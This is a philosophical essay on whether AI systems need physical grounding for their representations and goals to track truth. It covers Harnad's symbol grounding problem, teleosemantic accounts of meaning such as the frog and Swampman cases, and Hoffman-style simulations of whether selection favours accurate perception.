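# Whether grounding in a physical environment is needed for AI goals and representations to track truth

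## The question and the ideas it rests on

The word "Paris" refers to a city, and so does a street map of it. Philosophers use the term "reference" for this relation, in which a word, picture or mental state stands for something in the world. People interpret the states of computers in the same way. In a weather program, one number stands for tomorrow's rainfall and another for the wind. Philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have long disputed whether such a number is about rain in its own right or only because people interpret it that way. An influential answer is that a system's states can be about the world in their own right only if the system is connected to a physical environment through sensors and, usually, a body that acts. If that is right, a machine cut off from the world could rearrange symbols without ever being right or wrong about anything. It also could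 not have goals that concern the world, because a goal has to be about something before anything can count as reaching it.

This answer combines several claims, some of which can be true without the others. Someone can accept that a machine needs a connection to the world but deny that it needs a body to have one. A machine can also have a body and refer to its surroundings but still be wrong about them, as a badly calibrated thermostat is.

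### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), which criticized the theory that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rule. He defined a symbol strictly, as a physical token with an arbitrary shape, such as a mark on paper or an event in a digital computer. Explicit rules combine the tokens by shape alone. People can still interpret the whole system, for example by reading the marks "1 + 1 = 2" as a truth about numbers. Harnad asked how that interpretation could be intrinsic to the system, when it seems merely "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

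Harnad's example is a person who has to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains one string of unknown characters with another, so looking them up never reveals what any of them mean. The task is very difficult but possible for a person who already speaks a language. Cryptologists have done something close to it with ancient scripts, because they had a first language and knowledge of the world to draw on. Harnad thinks the task is impossible for a learner with no first language, and that a purely symbolic machine is in the same position.

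The philosopher John Searle had made a related argument in 1980 with his Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for answering one string of characters with another. Readers outside cannot tell his replies from a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. Searle concluded that a computer running the same rules would understand nothing either. Harnad used the same example, but Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that he and Searle were asking different questions. Searle doubted that AI of any design could understand. Harnad was asking how a machine's symbols could mean something, whether or not the machine understood them, and he thought the problem had a solution.

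### Horses, stripes and robots

Harnad sketched a solution that builds symbols up from the senses. When a horse casts its shape on a retina or a camera, the system forms an analogue copy of that projection, which he calls an iconic representation. These copies let the system judge whether two views are alike, but not identify what they show, because the shapes of horses, mules and donkeys blend into one another. To identify a horse, the system needs a categorical representation, a filter that keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from things one might confuse with them. Harnad proposed that a neural network could learn this filter from examples, given feedback about the right name. The word "horse" then attaches to whatever passes the filter. Once "horse" and "stripes" are both grounded in the senses, the system can define "zebra" as a horse with stripes, and someone who has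 never seen a zebra could recognise one from that definition. Most words can be defined through other words in this way, provided that the most basic ones are grounded directly in the senses.

Coelho Mollo and Millière object that the scheme ties words to other representations, namely sensory copies and filters, but leaves open how those connect to the world. Resemblance might connect them, but then resemblance would be what grounds the words. Harnad partly concedes the point, since he says that an icon no more means a horse than the image in a camera does. On his account, a causal history of looking, responding and receiving feedback connects his categories to horses. That is a sensible reply, but it makes grounding depend on causal history, and it is no longer obvious that only eyes and limbs can provide one.

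Harnad also wanted a harder test than Alan Turing's, in which a machine has to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, proposed a "Total Turing Test" for robots, in which the candidate must do everything a person can do among real objects and people, indistinguishably from a person. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, relabelled the typed version T2 and the robotic one T3. Both are meant to last a lifetime, unlike the short, controlled Turing tests that language models now reliably pass. He gave two reasons for preferring T3. The first was that many species can deal with objects without language, but he knew of none that has language without being able to deal with objects, so he suspected that verbal skill depends on bodily skill. The second was that T3 avoids the Chinese Room objection, because the man in the room can do everything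 a program does but not everything a seeing robot does. Receiving only the output of the robot's cameras would leave out part of what it does, and if he looked for himself in place of the cameras, he would actually be seeing.

Searle would not have accepted this. As *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) describes his view, a room fitted with cameras and microphones still does not understand Chinese. The two sides disagree about whether a sensor merely supplies more symbols to the thinker or is part of the thinker. Hauser (1993) objects in *Reaping the Whirlwind* that the case for the upgrade conflicts with Harnad's other claim, that no behavioural test gives even probable grounds for attributing thought. This objection matters much more if T3 is a test for consciousness than if it is a test for grounding, and Harnad (2003) separates the two in an encyclopedia entry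 also titled *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. He defines grounding there as the capacity to pick out what one's symbols refer to, and holds that it is necessary for meaning but perhaps not sufficient, because a robot might pass T3 and feel nothing.

### What "grounding" can mean

Since 1990 the word "grounding" has come to cover several kinds of connection. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, distinguish three. Sensorimotor grounding, Harnad's kind, is contact with things through perception and action. A person who has gripped a wet rope can connect the word "grip" to that experience as well as to other words. Causal-informational grounding requires a reliable channel, of any kind, from a thing to the state that stands for it. Astronomers' readings of pulsars are grounded in this way because they depend on what pulsars do, even though no astronomer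 has touched one. Social grounding comes from belonging to a community whose members give and ask for reasons. Someone who asserts that snow is white can be asked to back it up, and on this view being answerable in that way is part of meaning something.

Deferring to experts is related to the social sense, but it requires less of a speaker than defending one's assertions does. A speaker who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still use "elm" to refer to elms, because other people in the community can tell the difference. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) borrows this example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam and compares a vocabulary to a codebook that a community maintains and each speaker consults. A system might be able to defer to experts without being able to defend its assertions. This matters for language models, whose critics and defenders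 disagree about what a machine can inherit from human text.

In people all these connections occur together, so it is easy to mistake one for another, especially grounding for embodiment. Embodiment means having a body that senses and acts on a physical environment. It is one possible source of grounding, and an obvious one, but a seismograph carries information about earthquakes without being able to act on the ground. People, too, know about quarks and ancient cities through instruments and testimony, as Coelho Mollo and Millière note in a later blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They also argue that embodiment is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Whether they are right about machines depends on particular cases, but grounding and embodiment are distinct ideas.

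### A thermostat that reads three degrees high

Like grounding, truth needs careful treatment, as the example of a thermostat shows. The thermostat is set to 20 degrees Celsius on a cold day, and its sensor reads 3 degrees too high. If the room is at temperature *T*, the reading is *r* = *T* + 3. The heater runs while *r* is below 20, meaning *T* is below 17, so the room settles at about 17 degrees with the reading at 20.

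A thermostat is not a symbol system by Harnad's definition. He uses it to illustrate the difference between following a rule and merely behaving in accordance with one, since it contains no statement of when to turn on the furnace. It does have an internal state that varies with the temperature and controls the furnace. It also has a minimal body, which senses the room and warms it.

The thermostat's reading varies with the temperature of the room, but it varies just as reliably with the air touching the sensor and with the sensor's own physical condition. Information alone cannot determine which of these the reading refers to. It also cannot show that the reading is wrong. This thermostat reliably reads 20 when the room is at 17, so judging by that correlation alone, "20" means 17 degrees and the thermostat is never mistaken. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026)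 describes the usual solution. A genuine representation must be capable of error, so theories of representation add the idea of a function, on which a state represents what it is supposed to respond to rather than everything that happens to cause it. Evolution or learning can supply the function (teleosemantics is the theory that bases meaning on such a history of selection), and for some artefacts the designers' intentions may supply it. The manufacturer meant this thermostat to read 20 when the room is at 20, so by that standard the reading refers to the room and is wrong.

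This reference depends partly on the thermostat itself and partly on what people use it for. If everyone forgot what thermostats were for, the room would still cause the reading, but there would no longer be a standard by which the reading could be wrong. To that extent, Harnad's worry about parasitic meaning applies to the thermostat too.

Accuracy is the match between a representation's content and the facts. The thermostat is inaccurate because it is off by 3 degrees at every temperature, but it is very sensitive to the facts. If the room had been at 15, it would have read 18 instead of 20. A broken gauge stuck at 20 is accurate by luck if the room happens to be at 20, but it isn't sensitive to the facts, since it would read 20 at any temperature. Truth tracking, as the term is used here, requires that a representation is accurate and that it would have been different if the facts had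 been different. Floridi and colleagues make a similar distinction for statements. They count truthful content as information, but as knowledge only if it is supported, and an unsupported statement can still be true by accident.

The stuck gauge has the worse fault. The thermostat is wrong every time, but subtracting 3 from each reading makes it track the truth, because the readings already contained all the information and were only mislabelled. No fixed correction would make the stuck gauge track the truth, even if its reading happens to be right today. A system's current accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a small repair could make it track the truth.

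### What the thermostat's goal is

Goals raise two further questions. The first is whether a goal is about the world or about an input. The thermostat's behaviour on an ordinary day fits at least three descriptions: it aims at a room of 20 degrees and misses because of a bad sensor, it aims at a room of 17 and succeeds, or it aims at a reading of 20 and succeeds. A warm lamp beside the sensor would stop the heater while the room goes cold. That counts against the aim of 17 degrees, at least as a description of success, but the result could still be either a mistake about the room or a success in reaching the desired reading. Nothing in the mechanism settles which it is, because the thermostat has no second measurement of the room that could show the reading to be false. If the goal is about the room at all, that is because the people who built and installed the device wanted a warm room rather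 than a particular reading. The distinction matters little for a thermostat, but it matters in practice for a system capable enough to interfere with its own sensors.

The other question is whether the goal is the correct thing to want. Suppose an engineer repairs the sensor and the goal is plainly about the room. Twenty degrees may still be the wrong temperature, because the room is a wine cellar or because the occupants sleep badly in the warmth. No thermometer, however good, can detect this kind of mistake, because doing so requires a standard from outside the device, such as what the occupants need. Philosophers disagree about whether any such standard holds independently of what anybody wants. Conversely, if the occupants sleep best at 17 degrees, the faulty thermostat keeps the room at the right temperature for them even though its reading is false.

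### What corrects a system when it is wrong

The thermostat cannot detect its own error, but a shivering occupant may. She can compare it with a second thermometer and recalibrate the sensor, or she can turn the dial up to 23. If she turns the dial, the room settles at 20 degrees and she stops complaining, but the reading is still 3 degrees too high. Feedback on the outcome has given her the temperature she wanted without correcting the false representation.

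Much of the dispute about grounding depends on this difference, because living things and machines receive very different feedback. In physical selection, traits or goals persist because their bearers survive or reproduce in the physical world. In machine learning, training adjusts a model's numerical parameters to reduce a loss or increase a reward that people chose. A designer-set goal is one whose standard of success comes from people, whether they set it directly, as with the dial on the wall, or imposed it through training.

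The cases can be compared by their source of correction, meaning whatever changes or removes a system's states when they are wrong. For a frog this may be hunger and death, for a language model the error in its predictions, for a trained agent a reward, and for a mathematical proof a program that rejects invalid steps. One can then ask which mistakes each source would catch and which it would leave in place. This comparison is more useful than sorting the cases by whether the system has a body, because the thermostat has one and its dial still leaves it wrong all winter.

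## A frog that snaps at pellets: meaning from a history of selection

A frog will starve to death surrounded by food that doesn't move. It chooses its prey by size and movement, so it will leap at a dangled scrap of meat or almost any other small moving object. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues described this behaviour in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959). They also recorded from single optic nerve fibres while using magnets to move objects in front of the frog's eye.

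One group of fibres fired when a small dark object moved into their part of the visual field, and went on firing if it stopped there. They did not respond to changes in the general lighting or to the straight edges of large objects. The researchers waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye and got no response. When they placed a fly-sized object on the photograph and moved only the object, the fibres fired strongly. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together, the fibres did not fire.

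The researchers were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", in a passage that Active Archives' *A system for detecting an accessible bug* reproduces. The recordings show what makes the fibres fire, but not whether that name is right. In an example philosophers like to use, someone tosses the frog a lead pellet, which it catches and swallows. The fibres respond to the pellet just as they would to a fly, and nothing in the optic nerve has broken down. So if the frog has mistaken the pellet for a fly, as it is natural to say, something other than the present state of the nerve must make this a mistake.

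### How a function makes error possible

If a state stands for whatever causes it, the frog isn't mistaken about the pellet, just as the miscalibrated thermostat wasn't mistaken about the room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who glimpses a small fox and believes she has seen a cat. On this view, small foxes are among the causes of such beliefs, so her belief means "a cat or a small fox is present", and it is true. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because each apparent error adds another "or" to the meaning.

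Teleosemantics avoids the problem by asking what a state is for. Applied to the frog, the argument has four steps:

1. Where frogs evolved, small dark moving things were often insects, so the firing of these fibres carried information about food.
2. The firing set off the snap of the tongue, so this information guided what the frog did.
3. Frogs with this wiring caught more food and left more offspring than frogs without it, so the wiring spread.
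4. The wiring exists today because it fed earlier frogs. Its function is to direct the tongue at food, and it can fail to perform that function.

When the frog snaps at a pellet, the fibres fire but there is no food. On this theory, the firing is an error because the wiring has failed to do what it was selected to do.

The philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan is the best-known defender of this historical notion of function, in works such as *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989). On this view, a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its kind did that explains why the kind persisted. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so pumping is the heart's function. A heart that has stopped still has that function, which is why a doctor can call it defective. No moral or practical "ought" follows from having a function, since nobody is obliged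 to help a tapeworm's hooks perform theirs.

Millikan and the philosopher Fred Dretske disagree about how reliable the information has to be. Dretske began with a strict definition, under which a signal indicates a condition only if, in suitable background circumstances, the signal guarantees that the condition holds. A doorbell that rings because of a short circuit does not indicate that anyone is pressing the button, whatever its makers intended. Since nothing can indicate falsely in this sense, Dretske defined a representation as a state with the function of indicating something. That function can come from learning as well as evolution. According to Stich's summary of Dretske's account of belief, conditioning connects an internal state to a movement because the state indicates something useful, and indicating it then becomes the state's function.

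Millikan's theory requires less of the signal and focuses more on what uses it. A representation passes from a producer, such as the frog's visual system, to a consumer, such as the mechanism that shoots out the tongue. It means the condition that had to hold for the consumer to succeed in the way that kept such consumers in existence. For example, when a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive. Diving helped earlier beavers when there was real danger, so the slap means that there is danger there and then. It would still mean this if most slaps were false alarms, as long as enough of them came with real danger.

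Selection can therefore give a state a meaning without making it reliable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a snap uses 1 unit of energy and a fly supplies 20. Snapping then gains the frog energy on average whenever more than one in 20 of the small moving things it snaps at is a fly, so the wiring could spread even if nine snaps in ten were mistakes. How far selection favours accuracy in general is a separate question, which researchers have studied with simulated foragers. Selection also acts on populations, so it can't correct an individual frog that swallows a pellet, and it will change later frogs only if pellets are common and harmful enough to affect how many offspring frogs leave.

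A reader commenting on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue that applies teleosemantics to neural networks, asks how past selection could make a new kind of response a mistake. If nobody's ancestors ever saw a cow at night, selection never penalised the brain's horse detector for responding to one. Millikan's theory doesn't require such a penalty. On her account, the detector represents horses because its responses to horses explain why it persisted, so responding to a cow is a mistake. Likewise, snapping at a pellet can be an error even if no frog has met one before.

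### Fly, food or small dark thing

The flies that ancestral frogs caught were also food and small, dark, moving things, so it is unclear which of these the firing represents. The frog was wrong about the pellet if the firing represents a fly or food, but not if it represents a small, dark, moving thing. PhilPapers' *Teleological Accounts of Mental Content* describes this kind of indeterminacy as the main objection to teleosemantics.

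The philosopher Jerry Fodor pressed the objection with an imaginary pond where all flies are small dark moving things and all small dark moving things are flies. Snapping at flies is then exactly as useful as snapping at small dark moving things, so selection can't favour either description. No real pond is like this, but the problem doesn't require a perfect match. The philosopher Karen Neander imagined antelopes in which selection favoured an altered form of haemoglobin. It took up more oxygen, so the animals could graze on higher ground, where a better diet improved their chances of reproducing. All of these effects helped the trait to spread, so each could count as its function. Likewise, the frog's wiring responded to small dark things, helped the frog catch them and so helped feed it, and any of these could be its function.

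Millikan answers that the firing means food. The tongue mechanism exists because it fed frogs, which it could do only when food was there. Critics reply that an infected fly would not have helped the frog either, nor would a healthy one with a crow nearby, so the firing ought to mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan responds that nothing reaching the frog's eye carries information about infections or crows, so the visual system could not have had the function of producing such a specific signal. The distinction is reasonable, since a small moving shape is some evidence of food but no evidence about crows. But it makes the meaning depend on what the eye can detect as well as on what must be present for the tongue to feed the frog.

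For Neander, what the firing represents depends on what the frog's visual system can detect. A visual system can't have been selected for a sensitivity it never had, and the frog's responds to small, dark, moving objects but not to nutrition. So on her view the firing represents something small, dark and moving. She thinks this also fits how vision scientists explain perception, which starts from the surface features of things. On this account, a frog that swallows a pellet makes no perceptual error, though a frog with certain brain damage does when it tries to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs. Neander can also explain why the firing represents an object rather than the light on the retina. Selection favoured responding to the light because that was a way of responding to objects, not the other way round.

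Other philosophers have proposed "small, dark, moving food" or simply "fly", and some accept that there is no precise answer. Dennett (1988) takes the last position in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, using the example of a detector that many animals have for patterns symmetrical about a vertical axis. Before people built churches and bridges, the main source of such patterns was another animal facing the viewer. It therefore makes sense to read the signal as "someone is looking at you" and to treat other symmetrical patterns as false alarms, which are acceptable because the detector is fast. But Dennett denies that any deeper fact makes this the one correct reading. When two accounts of a function fit the evidence equally well, he thinks there is nothing further to discover.

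This seems the most plausible view of the frog. Its firing fibres give it one crude test for prey, and the example gives it no second test that could show the first to be wrong. Dretske noticed the same problem in ocean bacteria that use tiny internal magnets to steer down towards the low-oxygen mud they need. Someone holding a bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths. The bacteria may have been wrong about where the mud was, or right about the local magnetic field and unlucky. Dretske suggested that a creature represents the more distant thing, here the mud, only if it can learn new ways of detecting it. This looks too strict as a requirement on all representation, since it would rule out innate perception, and he later seems to have dropped it. Such learning is still good evidence in particular cases. If a frog learned to avoid pellets by smell or taste, observers would have a much better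 reason to say that it was looking for food.

### A duplicate with no past

The philosopher Donald Davidson raised a different problem for historical theories in his essay *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). He imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree near him in a swamp and reduces him to his elements. By coincidence, the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him. This "Swampman" leaves the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends and greets them in English. It moves into his house and appears to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell it from Davidson.

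Davidson concluded that Swampman means nothing by his words and has no thoughts, at least at first. He can't recognise friends he has never met, and he didn't learn the word "house" in a setting that would give it meaning. Davidson meant a person's causal history rather than natural selection, and he added in a footnote that Swampman only needs time to acquire one. Standard teleosemantics implies the same about Swampman's first moment, but for a different reason. Selection played no part in producing him, so his eyes are not for seeing and none of his brain states has a function or a meaning.

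Many people find this hard to believe of someone who can hold a conversation. It is even harder to believe if Swampman is conscious, as a perfect copy of a conscious brain might well be. When he looks at a tomato, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that experience already sounds like a state that could be true or false.

Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition is mistaken. Everything in nature as intricate as an eye has a history of selection, so people assume one even in a story that rules it out. They compare this to people in 1700 imagining water that wasn't H<sub>2</sub>O, which is impossible if water is H<sub>2</sub>O. Thinking might depend on history as being someone's child does, since a perfect duplicate of a woman's daughter would not be her daughter. David Papineau, another defender of teleosemantics, allows that Swampman might have thoughts but says that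 the theory describes only what meaning is in the actual world. The philosopher Peter Schulte objects that this concedes too much, because if meaning consists in something, there can't be meaning without it.

Some philosophers still tie meaning to function but define function without reference to history. Bence Nanay holds roughly that a trait's function is whatever it could do that would contribute to the organism's fitness. On that definition, Swampman's eyes have a function as soon as he exists, though critics doubt that it is really a theory of functions. Nicholas Shea's theory is somewhere in between. He counts a state's past contributions to the individual's survival, so Swampman could presumably begin to acquire functions once his brain had kept him alive for a while.

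A frog formed in the same accident would catch flies as well as any other frog, and its optic nerve would be just as sensitive to them. An animal therefore doesn't need a history of selection to respond to the facts. Selection can explain how real animals came to do so, and it supplies a standard by which snapping at a pellet is a mistake. But a frog with no such history would also starve on a diet of pellets, which suggests that an animal's present needs could supply such a standard too. Swampman therefore counts more against the claim that meaning requires a history of selection than against the claim that selection can produce meaning.

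### Can a vending machine mean anything?

Millikan extends her theory to things with no evolutionary history of their own, such as vending machines that recognise coins, by distinguishing direct from derived functions. A mechanism's direct function is what selection favoured earlier mechanisms of its kind for doing. The things a mechanism produces can then have functions derived from its own. The mechanism that changes the pattern on an octopus's skin has the direct function of camouflage. The pattern it produces on a particular patch of seabed has the derived function of hiding the octopus there, even if no octopus has rested on such a patch before. Millikan uses this extension to explain how new thoughts can have meanings although evolution never selected them individually.

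Tools can get derived functions from people's intentions. In an example from *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, someone uses a screwdriver to drive a particular screw into a particular piece of wood, and the screwdriver inherits the function of doing that. On this account, a designed device has a real function and can malfunction. But the function comes from a person, which leaves open whether the device has any meaning of its own.

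Dennett approached that question through an American drinks machine with a device for accepting quarters, which he called a "two-bitser". A quarter puts the device into a state that Dennett labels Q. Some metal slugs do too, and accepting them counts as an error only because the machine's makers and owners wanted it to detect quarters. Now suppose that someone ships the machine to Panama. Standard machines can't distinguish Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from American quarters, because American mints struck both from the same stock. If the local Pepsi franchise chooses the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, state Q now means "quarter-balboa" and an American quarter counts as a slug, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

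Fodor and Searle would accept all of this and conclude that the machine doesn't really mean anything. On their view, its purposes come from the people who use it, just as an encyclopedia is about the world only because people write and read it. Turning the encyclopedia into a computer that answers questions would not change that, however much it seemed to understand. Human thoughts are supposed to be different, because what a person means doesn't depend on anyone else's interpretation. Dretske similarly called the functions that people give to devices "assigned", and looked for natural functions that don't depend on anyone's purposes.

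Dennett replied with another story, in which someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century hibernates inside a giant robot that has to protect the sleeper until 2401. The robot must find energy, avoid danger, negotiate with rival robots and make plans that its designer could not foresee. Dennett argued that if all the robot's meaning is borrowed because it was built to serve the sleeper, then human meaning is borrowed too, since natural selection built human beings as machines for preserving their genes. People can ignore that purpose and adopt others, but the robot might do the same. He concluded that evolved meaning is no more original than designed meaning, and that both can be indeterminate in the same way.

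The argument succeeds against the view that a thing's meaning is derived just because the thing was made for a purpose. But the frog and the two-bitser still differ. The two-bitser's owners can change what state Q means by deciding to use the machine for something else, whereas nobody can change what counts as food for a frog by deciding to. Natural selection also has no intentions from which the frog's states could derive their meaning. Dennett would treat these differences as less important, because he thinks all claims about function, including biological ones, involve interpretation.

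Even so, the robot, though a machine, is in one respect more like the frog than the drinks machine. For four centuries its sleeping designer can't reinterpret or repair its states, and it keeps going only if its signals for energy and danger are right often enough. Dretske accepted something close to this. He told Dennett that an artefact could acquire meaning of its own by learning from its environment, though it could not have any when it was first made. Dennett thought this gave learning a special status it didn't deserve, because evolution also works by trial and error, only over many lifetimes. If either process can produce meaning that doesn't depend on an interpreter, a machine could have such meaning too, provided that something other than its owners' wishes determined which of its states survived. Some philosophers would add that the machine's own survival must also be at stake.

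## Simulated foragers: does survival reward seeing the truth?

A frog that snaps at every small dark thing can prosper even if most of its snaps catch nothing, so selection doesn't by itself make an animal's perceptions accurate. Many vision scientists still expect selection to have made them fairly accurate, because an animal that mistakes a tiger for a rabbit will probably be killed. But the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues have argued, first from simulations and later from theorems, that selection favours perceptions that suit an animal's needs over perceptions that show the world as it is.

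The simulations use a precise but undemanding definition of accuracy. A perceptual system is "veridical" if it preserves the structure of what it responds to. For amounts of food, that means keeping the order from small to large. An animal that sees green when there are more than 5 units of food and red otherwise is veridical, even though its vision is coarse. An animal that sees green for middling amounts and red for both very small and very large ones is not veridical, because its colours don't separate more food from less.

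### Exact knowledge against a quick guess

*Natural selection and veridical perceptions* (Mark, Marion and Hoffman, 2010) simulates animals with different perceptual systems competing for territories. In the simplest version, two animals choose in turn from three territories. Each territory holds a random amount of food, say between 1 and 100 units, and the food an animal gets counts as its fitness. A Truth animal sees every amount exactly and takes the best territory available. A Simple animal sees green if the amount is above a threshold and red if it isn't. It takes a green territory if there is one and otherwise picks at random. Gathering more information takes time and energy, so when the two types meet, the Simple animal chooses first and the Truth animal loses some fitness.

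With its best threshold, 100 divided by √3 or about 58, Simple averages about 70 units by the paper's formulas. All three territories are red about a fifth of the time, and Simple then gets about 30 units. Otherwise it gets a green territory, worth about 80 on average. An animal with exact knowledge would average about 75 if it chose first, only slightly more than Simple. Against Simple, that animal chooses second and averages about 55, before subtracting the energy it uses.

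Mark and colleagues also tried "interface" strategies, which need not preserve any of the world's order. These could drive both exact and order-preserving perception to extinction. They concluded only that natural selection need not favour veridical perception.

Truth loses to Simple entirely because its extra information takes time to gather and is deducted from its score. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) shows why, using a world with four equally likely states. It lists all 15 ways of sorting the states into categories and works out the best score each allows on three simple tasks. In 135 comparisons, one scheme kept all of another's distinctions and added more. The finer scheme scored higher in 90 of them and the same in the other 45. It never scored lower, because an animal can always ignore a distinction it doesn't need. Only deducting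 points for information could reverse the order. In one example, where a correct answer earns 1 point, a scheme that makes no distinctions overtakes a better-informed one when the deduction is more than about 0.31 points per bit.

Less information can also win when there is no penalty for having more, if it is the right information. Suppose the task is to report the first digit of the state. A scheme that separates 00 and 01 from 10 and 11 carries one bit and is always right. A scheme with the three categories {00, 10}, {01} and {11} carries 1.5 bits on average, but it is right only 75% of the time because it merges 00 and 10, which need different answers. Hoffman's more interesting argument relies on this effect. An animal with a limited number of percepts has to merge some states, and the best ones to merge may not be neighbours.

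### Perception as a desktop

Hoffman's interface theory compares perception to a computer desktop. A blue icon lets someone open or delete a document, although the document itself isn't blue or located on the screen. The icon is useful partly because it hides the circuits and voltages that would only get in the way. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020), which Hoffman co-wrote, applies the comparison to everything people perceive, treating space-time as the desktop and physical objects as icons on it.

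Proponents of the theory often cite an Australian jewel beetle whose males try to mate with dimpled, glossy brown beer bottles, which share some visible features with the females. Like the frog's response to pellets, the beetle's response worked well enough in the environment where it evolved. Most scientists would call the bottle an illusion and a female beetle real. Hoffman thinks that both are icons, and that the bottle merely reveals the beetle's interface.

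A small example shows why selection might produce such an interface. Suppose food comes in quantities from 1 to 8, worth 0, 1, 3, 6, 6, 3, 1 and 0 to an animal. Many real payoffs also peak in the middle. Prakash and colleagues mention oxygen and blood glucose, which are dangerous in both small and large amounts. The animal has only four percepts. It meets two patches, each equally likely to hold any of the eight quantities, and takes the one whose percept is worth more on average.

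The animal's percepts could group quantities by payoff into {1,8}, {2,7}, {3,6} and {4,5}. The better of the two patches is then worth 6 in seven cases out of 16, 3 in five cases, 1 in three cases and 0 in one. The average is (42 + 15 + 3 + 0) / 16 = 3.75, which is as much as an animal with perfect vision could get.

The percepts could instead group quantities in order, as {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6} and {7,8}. The two middle percepts are worth 4.5 on average and the outer two 0.5. Three quarters of the time, at least one patch shows a middle percept, so the animal earns 0.75 × 4.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 3.5. Selection therefore favours the payoff grouping, even though an animal that uses it can't tell the smallest amount of food from the largest.

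Such an animal's percepts track how good a patch is for it, which depends on both the patch and the animal, so the animal isn't exactly deceived. Its percepts are unreliable only about how much the patch contains, which doesn't depend on the animal. Hoffman's side argues that perception needn't represent even payoffs correctly, because selection only requires an animal to do slightly better than its competitors.

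### Two theorems

Prakash and colleagues count how often payoffs would conflict with the order of quantities in the world. With eight quantities and four possible payoffs, there are 4⁸ − 3⁸ = 58,975 ways to assign payoffs so that at least one quantity earns the maximum. Only about 240 of these, or 0.4%, consistently rise or consistently fall as quantity increases. This share approaches zero as the numbers of quantities and payoffs grow. They prove similar results for three other kinds of structure, including those behind the perception of symmetry and rotation, and conclude that the probability of veridical perception is zero.

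That conclusion depends on treating every assignment of payoffs as equally likely, including ones in which 4 units feed an animal, 5 poison it and 6 feed it again. The paper defends equal weights as the only unbiased choice and says that anyone who prefers others must justify them from the logic of natural selection. But sensing an amount is useful only if similar amounts have similar effects, which is a good reason to give such erratic assignments little weight. This undermines the figure of zero, but the example still stands because payoffs can still peak in the middle.

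The "fitness beats truth" theorem, which Prakash, Stephens and colleagues proved in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020), compares two ways animals can use uncertain evidence. *Three-Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (Worden, 2024) describes two animals that receive the same partial information about the resources in several territories. One uses the truth strategy, working out the most likely state of each territory and choosing as if that state were certain. The other uses the fitness strategy, averaging the payoff over all the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. The theorem shows that the fitness strategy does consistently better.

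Suppose the payoffs are those in the example, and the evidence gives patch A a 40% chance of holding 4 units, a 30% chance of 1 and a 30% chance of 8. Patch B certainly holds 3. The truth strategy picks A because its most likely quantity is 4, which is worth 6, but it earns an average of 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. The fitness strategy picks B and earns 3.

The theorem proves less than its name suggests. The fitness strategy uses all the probabilities, while its rival discards all but the most likely state, so the fitness strategy doesn't win this comparison by knowing less about the world. A forecaster who gives a 40% chance of rain is no less truthful than one who names only the most likely weather. An animal might make the same choices by going straight from sense data to expected payoff, without representing quantities at all. The theorem is compatible with this shortcut but doesn't show that animals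 use it.

### One set of percepts, several goals

All these results concern one payoff at a time. Suppose the animal in the example also lines its nest with the same material, and the payoff for nesting equals the quantity, from 1 to 8. The animal knows which goal it is pursuing, but it has to use the same four percepts for both.

The payoff grouping is useless for the second goal. Each of its percepts combines a small quantity with a large one, and the two average 4.5, so the animal does no better than if it chose at random. The ordered percepts average 1.5, 3.5, 5.5 and 7.5, and choosing the higher one earns 5.75 on average.

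| Percepts | First goal | Second goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,8}, {2,7}, {3,6}, {4,5} | 3.75 | 4.50 | 8.25 |
| {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6}, {7,8} | 3.50 | 5.75 | 9.25 |
| {1,2}, {3,6}, {4,5}, {7,8} | 3.69 | 5.63 | 9.31 |

When the two goals matter equally, the ordering that mirrors the world now beats the payoff grouping by a full point. It scores 0.25 lower on the first goal and 1.25 higher on the second, so it wins whenever the second goal matters more than a fifth as much as the first.

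The last row of the table is a reason for caution, because it merges 3 with 6, which breaks the order, yet does slightly better than the tidy ordering. (An uneven ordering, {1,2,3}, {4,5}, {6} and {7,8}, does better still, at 9.33.) *Between Interface and Truth* (Dalla Riva, 2026) helps explain why. The loss from merging two states depends on the squared difference between their values, averaged over the goals. For 1 and 8 this is (0 + 49) / 2 = 24.5, so giving them the same percept causes a large loss once quantity matters. For 3 and 4 it is 5, and for 3 and 6 it is 4.5, so the loss from confusing 3 with 6 is slightly smaller than from confusing 3 with 4.

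Dalla Riva proves that a single fixed set of percepts, if large enough, performs best when it keeps exactly the distinctions its tasks require. He calls this "ecological veridicality". If there are too few percepts, the best set drops the distinctions whose loss reduces performance least. An ecologically veridical set can fall well short of a complete picture of the world, because merging two states that never differ in value for any task doesn't reduce performance.

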